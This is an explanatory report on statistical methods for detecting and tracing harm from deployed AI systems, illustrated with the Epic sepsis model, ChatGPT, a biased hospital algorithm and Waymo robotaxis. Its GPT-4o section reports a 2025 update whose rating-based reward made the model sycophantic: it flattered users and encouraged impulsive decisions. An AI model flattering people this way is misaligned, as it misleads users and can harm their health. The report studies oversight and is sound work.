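| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The alarm comes in week 6. No week had more than five cases, and at the normal rate about one week in 19 has five or more by chance. An analyst judging each week alone would therefore have seen nothing unusual.

With these settings, and if cases occur independently, the pharmacy can expect a false alarm about once every three and a half years. It will detect a doubling after about five weeks on average, compared with nine for the single-week rule. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The right balance depends on what an alarm leads to. Several false alarms a year are acceptable if each only means that a pharmacist reads twenty conversations, but not if each shuts the chatbot down.

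When use varies, the pharmacy should subtract 3 for every 100,000 conversations instead of 3 every week, or a busy month will look like a rise in harm. A related method, the sequential probability ratio test, adds up the same kind of evidence but never resets the total to zero. It stops once there is enough evidence to conclude that harm has risen or that it hasn't, so it suits a one-time decision, such as whether to extend a new version from one town to the whole country.

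These methods work only with a sensible baseline for the normal level of harm. If the chatbot has given wrong doses since its launch, the pharmacy's history already includes the harm, and CUSUM will detect only a further increase. The baseline then has to come from somewhere else, such as the rate of poisonings among parents who asked a pharmacist instead.

The total can also rise because people have started looking harder. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) describe this as detection bias, where patients who get more tests have more of their problems found. Investigators should check whether the way of counting has changed before they look for a fault in the chatbot.

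One chart is rarely enough. If babies account for 5% of dose questions and the chatbot's accuracy on them falls from 98% to 78%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The pharmacy would need separate charts for babies, for each version and perhaps for each medicine, and forty charts with these settings would produce a false alarm about every five weeks. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point to newer methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, however many charts are running. These methods help, but they make each chart less sensitive, so it is better to choose a few groups in advance than to monitor every possible group.

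### Screening reports when exposure is unknown

A regulator that collects complaints about many chatbots usually does not know how much people use each one, so it cannot calculate expected cases as the pharmacy does. Drug regulators have had this problem for decades, and they handle it by comparing the reports about one drug with the reports about others. If liver damage makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports, the drug should be investigated.

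Suppose a regulator has 2,800 complaints about chatbots, 300 of them about one system:

| | About self-harm | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system in question | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All other systems | 50 | 2,450 | 2,500 |

Self-harm makes up 10% of the complaints about this system and 2% of the complaints about the others. The *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, is one share divided by the other, so here it is 5. If *a* and *b* are the numbers in the first row and *c* and *d* those in the second, the formula is

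PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

A ratio based on two or three reports could easily arise by chance, so analysts add further conditions. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) is at least 4, and the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1. The chatbot easily meets these conditions, with a chi-squared of about 62 and an interval from 3.2 to 7.7. Publications use different formulas for the ratio, and the choice affects the result. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, compare the system's share of self-harm reports with its share of all other reports, which gives 3.8 on the same numbers.

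A PRR of 5 doesn't mean that the system is five times as dangerous. The table contains only people who complained. As *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, such data leave out everyone who used the product and came to no harm, so nobody can calculate a risk from them. Three variations show how far the ratio can drift from the danger:

- The system's developer makes a billing error, and 700 angry customers complain. The 30 self-harm complaints are now 3% of 1,000, and the ratio drops from 5 to 1.5. The signal has disappeared, although the system is exactly as dangerous as before.
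- All the chatbots encourage self-harm equally. The ratio is then about 1, and the screening finds nothing.
- The system was built for people with depression. More of its users would harm themselves whatever chatbot they used, so the ratio is high even if the system helps them. (Separating the system from its users in this way is the business of causal investigation.)

Screening thousands of combinations of products and harms raises the same false-alarm problem as the weekly tests. Tan and colleagues note that the PRR treats each combination separately, which can inflate the share of false discoveries. Newer methods start from an expected count, which for the chatbot is 80 self-harm reports × 300/2,800, or 8.6, against 30 observed. They then estimate the ratio of observed to expected reports for all combinations together, and some pull ratios based on few reports towards what is typical of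 the whole database. This keeps a combination with two reports and 0.2 expected from ranking above one with 30 reports and 8.6 expected. Tan and colleagues also recommend that analysts report how strong and how uncertain a signal is, instead of labelling each combination "signal" or "no signal". An estimated ratio of 1.5 is much more informative with an interval from 1.45 to 1.65 than with one from 1.05 to 4.95.

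This kind of screening needs many reports that name the product and use consistent categories, and AI has few of them. It otherwise looks well suited to AI, because it needs no usage data from companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, covering everything from deepfakes to car crashes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes such news-based collections as broad but sparse on any specific topic. For most products, they have too few cases to compare.

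### Reports that arrive late

Reports also take time to arrive, so incident counts for the most recent months are nearly always too low. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles from 2014 to 2025 and found an average delay of 170 days between the event and the report. Incidents will therefore probably appear to have fallen after last month's software update, even if the update made no difference.

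Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by *nowcasting*. They use past data to estimate what fraction of reports arrive within one month, two months and so on, then scale up recent counts accordingly. If 30% of reports usually arrive within a month and 6 have arrived for September so far, the estimated total for September is 20. The estimate is rough because one more early report would raise it by more than three.

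Abraham and colleagues then divided the incidents by miles driven and tried to sort the results into phases like those of an epidemic, from "rare occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to a stable level. In "rapid expansion", incidents grow faster than use of the system. Self-driving vehicles were a good test because California requires companies to report collisions and miles, which provided reliable data for comparison. They found that statistical models using incidents drawn from news reports were inadequate on their own for judging risk, and recommended that a panel of experts decide with the models' help.

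For deepfake fraud, which uses fake video or audio of a real person, they had no direct measure of use comparable to miles driven. They estimated use from the number of GitHub users who had "starred" (bookmarked) popular deepfake programs, and used Google searches to adjust for media attention. Stars are a very weak measure of use, since thousands of people can star a program and never run it, while one criminal can use it to defraud hundreds. Using an expert panel seems reasonable when the data are this poor, but media coverage may influence the panel's judgment too.

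### Why most automated flags are wrong

Reports of harm come only after somebody has been hurt. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a paper written mostly by Google employees, says complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI in health. Companies therefore also run *classifiers*, models that read every conversation and flag those that look harmful.

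Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. A classifier flags 90% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, this happens:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. Harmless conversations are so common that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the harmful ones, even though the classifier is good. A company that counted every flag as a harmful conversation would overstate the harm about elevenfold.

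The number of flags is not a reliable way to detect a rise in harm, because the number of errors is not stable enough from month to month. If harmful conversations double from 100 to 200, the total number of flags rises from 1,089 to 1,178, or 8%. If harm stays the same but specificity falls from 99% to 98.9%, the total rises to 1,189. A new slang word or a popular horror film could cause a drop that small, and on a chart it would look like a doubling of harm.

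It is better to have people check a random sample of the classifier's flags each week and chart the estimated number of confirmed cases than to chart the number of flags. If reviewers check 200 flags and confirm 16, about 8% of that week's flags are real. Finding out what the classifier misses is much harder. Only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them would most likely find none. It is more practical to give the classifier harmful conversations written as tests and count how many it flags, although real harm may look different from the tests.

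Even a perfect classifier would detect only what appears in the conversation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* concludes that automated detection is necessary but not sufficient, and that some incidents are discovered only when an affected person reports them.

### Drift

Another way to get an early warning is to look for changes in what goes into a system or in how it behaves, before anyone knows whether the changes have hurt people. Dolin and colleagues divide changes in the data into three types. The examples here are the pharmacy's:

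- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, but the right answer to each question stays the same. In winter, more parents ask about babies.
- *Label shift*: the outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome still looks the same. In a flu epidemic, more of the children whose parents ask about fever have flu.
- *Concept drift*: the inputs stay the same, but the right answers change. A manufacturer doubles the strength of its paracetamol syrup. Parents ask the same questions, the chatbot gives the same answers in millilitres, and every answer is now twice the correct dose.

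An analyst detects covariate shift by comparing a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, works on a single number such as the child's age. For every age, the analyst calculates the share of children in each sample who are younger, then finds the age at which the two shares differ most. With 1,000 questions from each month, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points would be unlikely by chance, so if 40% of the children were under two in March and 55% in April, the inputs have changed.

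With a million questions from each month, a difference of 0.2 points is enough to count as drift. A difference that large nearly always exists, so a large company that tests this way will find drift constantly. Dolin and colleagues handle this by separating whether the data have changed from whether the system has got worse. To decide whether it has got worse, they set a margin in advance, say two percentage points of accuracy, and test whether the decline exceeds it.

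Many teams stop at the drift test because they lack the correct answers needed to measure accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, reports that teams use drift as a stand-in for performance. Drift is a poor stand-in because a system may cope well with a change in its inputs, such as more questions about babies. A system can also fail without any drift. In the syrup example, the questions stay the same, so a test on the inputs would find no drift while every answer was wrong. The pharmacy would learn of the danger sooner by subscribing to the manufacturer's announcements.

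A chatbot's own behaviour can also change, for instance when the model provider releases an update, but this is comparatively easy to detect. The pharmacy can ask the chatbot the same 500 dose questions every night and count the answers that give a dose above the label's maximum. This takes minutes and harms nobody, although it has the usual limits of a test.

### When the outcome comes late or never

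Checking whether a system has got worse eventually requires the correct answers for individual cases, which machine-learning researchers call *labels*. For a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 90 days, the labels take 90 days to arrive. Dolin and colleagues describe two ways of coping. One is to use an earlier or cheaper substitute, such as return within 30 days or hospital billing codes. The other is to have experts label only the most informative cases, typically those where the model's predictions are least certain.

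Substitute measures can change for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a change in a hospital's billing practice. Choosing cases for review because the model was uncertain can miss the errors it makes with confidence. For example, a chatbot that recommends double doses is unlikely to sound unsure.

Labelling errors also hide real increases. Hammad and colleagues explain that random mistakes in classifying outcomes usually make a difference look smaller than it is. Suppose the true rate of poisonings doubles from 2 to 4 per 100,000 conversations from one month to the next, but doctors wrongly attribute another 2 per 100,000 to the chatbot each month. The recorded rate then rises from 4 to 6 per 100,000, an increase of 50% instead of 100%.

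Monitoring is also difficult in medicine because acting on a prediction can make it false. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 50 of them would develop it without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the cases. The records now show 20 cases of sepsis among the 100 flagged patients, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%. More effective treatment would make the model appear even less accurate. A model retrained on these records will underestimate the risk that the warning signs indicate.

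Before a model goes into use, hospitals can avoid this by running it silently for a while, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. Once the model is in use, withholding warnings that might save someone is hard to justify, so it is usually better to compare death rates on wards that have the model with those on similar wards that don't.

The best-known case of a medical model that did worse than expected also concerns sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who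 had sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. The model's AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported.

Epic revised the model in 2022, and the news site STAT reported that the company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later tested the original model using only scores from before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture. On those scores, it did about as well as guessing. Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from data that reflected what the doctors already thought. These findings are about an old model and are little evidence of how current ones perform. But any hospital with the software already had the scores and outcomes needed to make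 the same comparison.

Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found a plan for surveillance after release for only 9% of the AI medical tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. The review looked at gaps in what makers report, so some makers may have plans they did not publish. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposals to models that make predictions, such as Epic's, and leave out chatbots, for which they think the statistical methods are not ready yet.

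## How harm is traced to a property of the system

When the pharmacy's alarm goes off, the analyst knows only that poisonings have become more common. The chatbot may have got worse, or more parents of babies may be using it, and these causes need different remedies.

### Why a high rate does not identify a cause

Suppose a rival chain's chatbot also answers questions about doses. It has 3 poisonings per 100,000 conversations, and the pharmacy's has 4, so the pharmacy's chatbot looks worse. But questions about babies are riskier than others, and the pharmacy gets more of them:

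| | Pharmacy | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about babies | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Poisonings among them | 10 | 6 |
| Rate per 100,000 | 10 | 12 |
| Other conversations | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| Poisonings among them | 2 | 9 |
| Rate per 100,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Overall rate per 100,000 | 4 | 3 |

The rival's chatbot has a higher rate both for babies and for everyone else. Its overall rate is lower only because a tenth of its conversations are about babies, while a third of the pharmacy's are. This is *confounding*, in which a difference between the users or settings of two systems makes one of them look more harmful than it is.

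To remove the confounding, the analyst calculates the rate that the pharmacy's own customers would have had with the rival's chatbot. A third of them would have had a rate of 12 and two thirds a rate of 2, which averages 5.3. Using the pharmacy's chatbot instead therefore changed their rate by 4 − 5.3 = −1.3. The difference between the two groups of customers added 5.3 − 3 = 2.3, so the observed gap is −1.3 + 2.3 = 1.

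This correction works only for differences that somebody recorded. If the pharmacy's customers also have sicker babies, and neither chain asks about that, the table won't show it. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that many causal explanations can produce identical data. Choosing between them takes an experiment or outside knowledge.

### Comparisons that can isolate a cause

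The easiest comparison is between the weeks before an update and the weeks after it. Most of the users stay the same, but much else can be different. The weather may change, a newspaper story may prompt more reports, or the company may add a complaints button. Investigators may then wrongly blame the update for a rise in reported harm, or wrongly credit it with a fall. If the pharmacy updates its chatbot because March was terrible, April will probably look better even if the update did nothing, since bad luck was partly why March was so bad.

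A group that did not get the update helps show how much of a rise in harm the update caused. Suppose the pharmacy updates the chatbot in its app but not the one on its website. Poisonings per 100,000 conversations rise from 2 to 4 in the app and from 2 to 3 on the website. Something other than the update caused the website's rise, so the analyst subtracts that rise from the app's: (4 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 1. Statisticians call this *difference in differences*. It assumes that the two rates would have moved together without the update, which the pharmacy can partly check by seeing whether they did in earlier months. A rollback gives another check. If the app's rate drops as soon as the old version returns, coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation.

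A staged release that randomly chooses who gets the new version first is even better. Any other differences between the two groups, including unrecorded ones, are then due to chance. The pharmacy should randomise customers rather than conversations, because someone who uses both versions may carry the effects of one over to the other. The drawback is that each group needs about 1.2 million conversations for an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 4 per 100,000 from a rate of 2 per 100,000. Companies therefore tend to measure something more common, such as users' ratings or answers that give a dose above the label's maximum, and the experiment then shows the update's effect only on that measure.

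Nobody can randomise customers between two competing companies. Analysts instead match users who are alike, babies with babies and winter with winter, and then ask how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain what remains. If the matched rates differ by a ratio *R*, the answer is

*E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1))

For a ratio of 2, *E* is 3.4. A hidden trait, such as premature birth, could explain the whole doubling only if it were at least 3.4 times as common among one chatbot's users and multiplied the risk of poisoning by at least 3.4. One of these figures could be smaller if the other were larger. For a ratio of 1.2, *E* is only 1.7, and hidden differences of that size are common.

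An audit varies one property while holding everything else fixed. Kusner and Loftus describe sending health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name that suggests the patient's ethnicity. The pharmacy could ask its chatbot the same 500 questions with access to prescription records switched on and then off. Like any test, an audit measures the system's output and not the outcome. Kusner and Loftus also warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

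### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented attempt to explain a chatbot's bad behaviour after release concerns GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024 and has since retired. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other criteria, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory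 and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

An example with invented numbers shows how adding a second reward signal can change which answer training favours. A user says he plans to stop taking his prescribed medicine because he feels fine. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so on its own it favours the candid answer. Users' ratings would give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the reward, the candid answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training favours the flattering answer.

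Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated tests and the A/B test than to the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

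The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. The model had been trained to earn approval, so its good ratings were not much of an independent check.

The release and its reversal took about five days:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday.
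- Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and users' feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This is fast because it leaves the model itself in place, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm.
- On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. It took around 24 hours, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

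These events are good evidence that the update as a whole caused the sycophancy. The behaviour appeared within days of the release, too quickly for users to have changed much, and OpenAI could bring back more balanced answers by restoring the old model.

OpenAI has much less evidence about which part of the update was responsible. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial separately but that they "may have played a part" in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

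OpenAI could have tested these suspicions by training eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three suspect changes, and giving them all the same prompts. If sycophancy appeared in every version with the ratings signal and in no other, the ratings would be the cause. If it appeared only when all three changes were present, the cause would be their interaction, which would also explain why separate tests had missed it. OpenAI reported no such experiment. It also did not count the people harmed, so the episode links the sycophancy to the update but does not link any injury to either.

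OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions.

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of a mental health emergency while using ChatGPT, and compared how different versions of the company's models respond.

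| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with signs of it | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages with signs of it | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use, after the updates | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers to hard cases, GPT-5 against GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
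| Desired answers in hard automated tests, older and newer GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. For every million weekly users, the estimates equal about 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 in each of the other two groups, with some people in more than one. OpenAI warns that the figures may change significantly as its methods improve, because conversations this rare are hard to detect.

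The version comparisons all favour the newer model, but they are less conclusive than the percentages make them look. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, and two people judging by coin toss would agree on half. For real use, OpenAI published only the relative fall in undesired answers, so a reader cannot tell whether they went from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The fall in undesired answers about suicide coincided with both the new model and additional safeguards, so it is hard to attribute to either.

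The automated tests may also overstate the improvement shown in the table. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built them around cases that the existing models were not yet handling well. If two equally good models each fail on 10% of questions, but not the same ones, then on a test made up entirely of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%. Between the August and October 2025 versions, scores on OpenAI's new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance rose by 65 and 47 percentage points, while scores on two self-harm tests it already had rose by 6 and 9 points. However, the update was aimed partly at the new areas, so a real improvement would also produce larger gains there, and it is not possible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

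Even perfect scores would measure only ChatGPT's answers, not what happened to the people who read them. People who are already in distress may turn to ChatGPT for help, so the 0.15% figure is not evidence that it makes anyone suicidal, nor is the figure evidence that ChatGPT is harmless to them.

Linking the conversations to outcomes would take four things. Users would have to consent to researchers combining their conversations with their health records. The researchers would need a measure of each person's distress before the study period, to compare people who started out alike. They would also need a comparison group, which OpenAI could create by releasing a new version to users in random order over several weeks. Finally, they would have to count outcomes such as emergency admissions in the same way for both groups, without knowing who had which version.

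Such a study would be large but feasible. Suppose 1% of people who show signs of suicidal planning need emergency care for self-harm within a month, and a better model would reduce that to 0.8%. Detecting the difference would take about 35,000 people in each group, or 70,000 in total. At a rate of 0.15%, about 47 million weekly users would include that many people with such signs, and ChatGPT has many more users. Getting consent and access to records would be harder than finding enough people.

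OpenAI has also compared ChatGPT's answers with and without a single feature. In a later update on sensitive conversations, it described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between answers produced with the summaries and answers produced without them. This is a sensible way to check for side effects, but the events of April 2025 showed that users do not always prefer what is good for them.

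### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Researchers can learn much more about a system when they have the outcomes, as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed. The study examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems were using to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015, along with its inputs, the quantity it was built to predict, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a system in use.

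Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile, above which the hospital put patients forward automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at any given score. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to qualify, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those put forward automatically, rather than 17.7%.

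The algorithm did not use race. The bias came from its training target, next year's medical costs, which its makers used as a stand-in for medical need. Its cost predictions were fair. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Whatever the reasons, patients who receive less care cost less, so accurate cost predictions underestimate their need.

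So far this is an explanation that fits the data. To test it, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, with race left out each time, and changed only the labels that the models learned from:

| Label | Share of Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
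| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the system somewhat less accurate at finding high-cost patients. Everything else stayed the same, so the label must have caused the difference. The account of GPT-4o included no experiment of this kind.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This reduction reflects a change in who would qualify for help, and the study did not follow patients under a corrected algorithm to see whether their health improved.

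Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

The bias was visible only to someone who compared health instead of cost, and the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, also depended on the choice of measure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, while the developer replied that its scores meant the same for both groups. Both claims can be true. For example, if there are 100 people in each of two groups, 50 people in the first and 20 in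 the second might reoffend. If the tool labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk, and 60% of those labelled in each group reoffend, the label means the same for both. But the tool has wrongly labelled 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). An investigator has to decide which measure defines the harm before looking for its cause.

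### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Human drivers are the obvious comparison for Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper from Waymo, compared their crash rates over 56.7 million robotaxi miles, using police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for human drivers. It split crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

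In July 2026 came an independent check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Their main difficulty was reporting. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers made the two sides comparable:

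1. They took the reports that companies had filed for 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates.
2. They removed events in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This eliminated about a quarter of the crashes.
3. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted. One in which somebody complained of pain but then left the scene did not. Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes passed, 64 of them involving Waymo cars without a driver.
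4. They divided those 64 crashes by Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers' police-reported crashes by the 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years.

Waymo's rate was about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate. It was below the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, it was 4% above the human rate.

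Dividing by miles is not enough to make such a comparison valid. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out that validity also depends on the area, road type, operating conditions and how researchers build the benchmark. Most of the dispute about Waymo concerns these choices.

The third step depends on judgement, so different judges would get different numbers. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person standard to a set of crashes like IIHS's. The model rated 27% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 22%. If the extra crashes were spread evenly across companies, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to about 60%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may also explain the weaker result in San Francisco. Other errors favour human drivers.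 Companies risk penalties if they leave out a crash, while a person may leave one unreported to avoid a higher insurance premium, so the recorded crash rate for human drivers is probably too low.

Road types are harder to match between driverless cars and human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The 68% figure therefore applies to city streets and may not hold on freeways.

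Empty seats distort comparisons of injuries. A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those with driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap. Whether to correct for this depends on the question. Fewer people in cars does mean fewer people hurt, but it is not evidence of better driving. (Cars with passengers may also take different routes at different times, so the correction brings in some confounding of its own.)

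Jang's study has a better example of a misleading measure. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle was towed. Companies reported 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Automated cars were towed more often because a company will send a tow truck whenever its car cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. They were not more badly damaged, and were usually standing still when hit. By the usual definition, serious crashes while reversing looked ten times as common among automated cars as among human drivers, but none were left when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

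Critics also object to the benchmark, because human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA calls the standard set by human drivers "way too low". This objection does not show that the 68% figure is wrong. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce crashes should compare them with the drivers it has. But a regulator asking whether Waymo's cars are as safe as they could be would do better to compare them with sober, attentive drivers or another company's cars.

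Waymo's crash rate cannot at present be compared with other companies' because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise, a former rival, had 50 police-reportable crashes in IIHS's data, but its rate cannot be calculated. Jang avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, one car strikes for every car that is struck, a ratio of 1. Automated cars struck another vehicle only 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. The method assumes that how often a car gets hit depends only on how much it drives. If automated cars brake abruptly, other drivers will hit them more often and the ratio will make them look safer than they are, though Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving when they were hit.

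Waymo has driven much further since IIHS's study period. It reports that its cars had covered about 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. By its own calculations, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury (roughly 3 instead of 58) and 82% fewer that set off an airbag than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

All of these comparisons concern the whole system: the sensors, the software, the choice of roads, the maintenance and a driver that never gets tired. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the streets where they operate, but weak evidence about which property accounts for the lower crash rate.

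### Which properties have support in more than one system

The evidence is strongest for tracing harm to the training signal. Changing only the hospital algorithm's label changed who qualified for help, and the manufacturer found the same bias in its own data. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that predicting cost was standard across the industry. For chatbots, the evidence is the earlier experiment, in which tuning language models to sound warm made them less accurate, and OpenAI's suspicion about user ratings. In each case, developers trained a system on something easy to measure that was close to what they wanted but not the same, and the difference caused the fault. Only the hospital study measured patients' health, however, and even there the harm was a missed place in a programme, not a worsening illness.

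Evidence about memory is much more limited. In some cases, OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in its own product, but it had no evidence of a broader effect. The effect would be easy to study, because a company can switch memory off for a random group of users without retraining the model.

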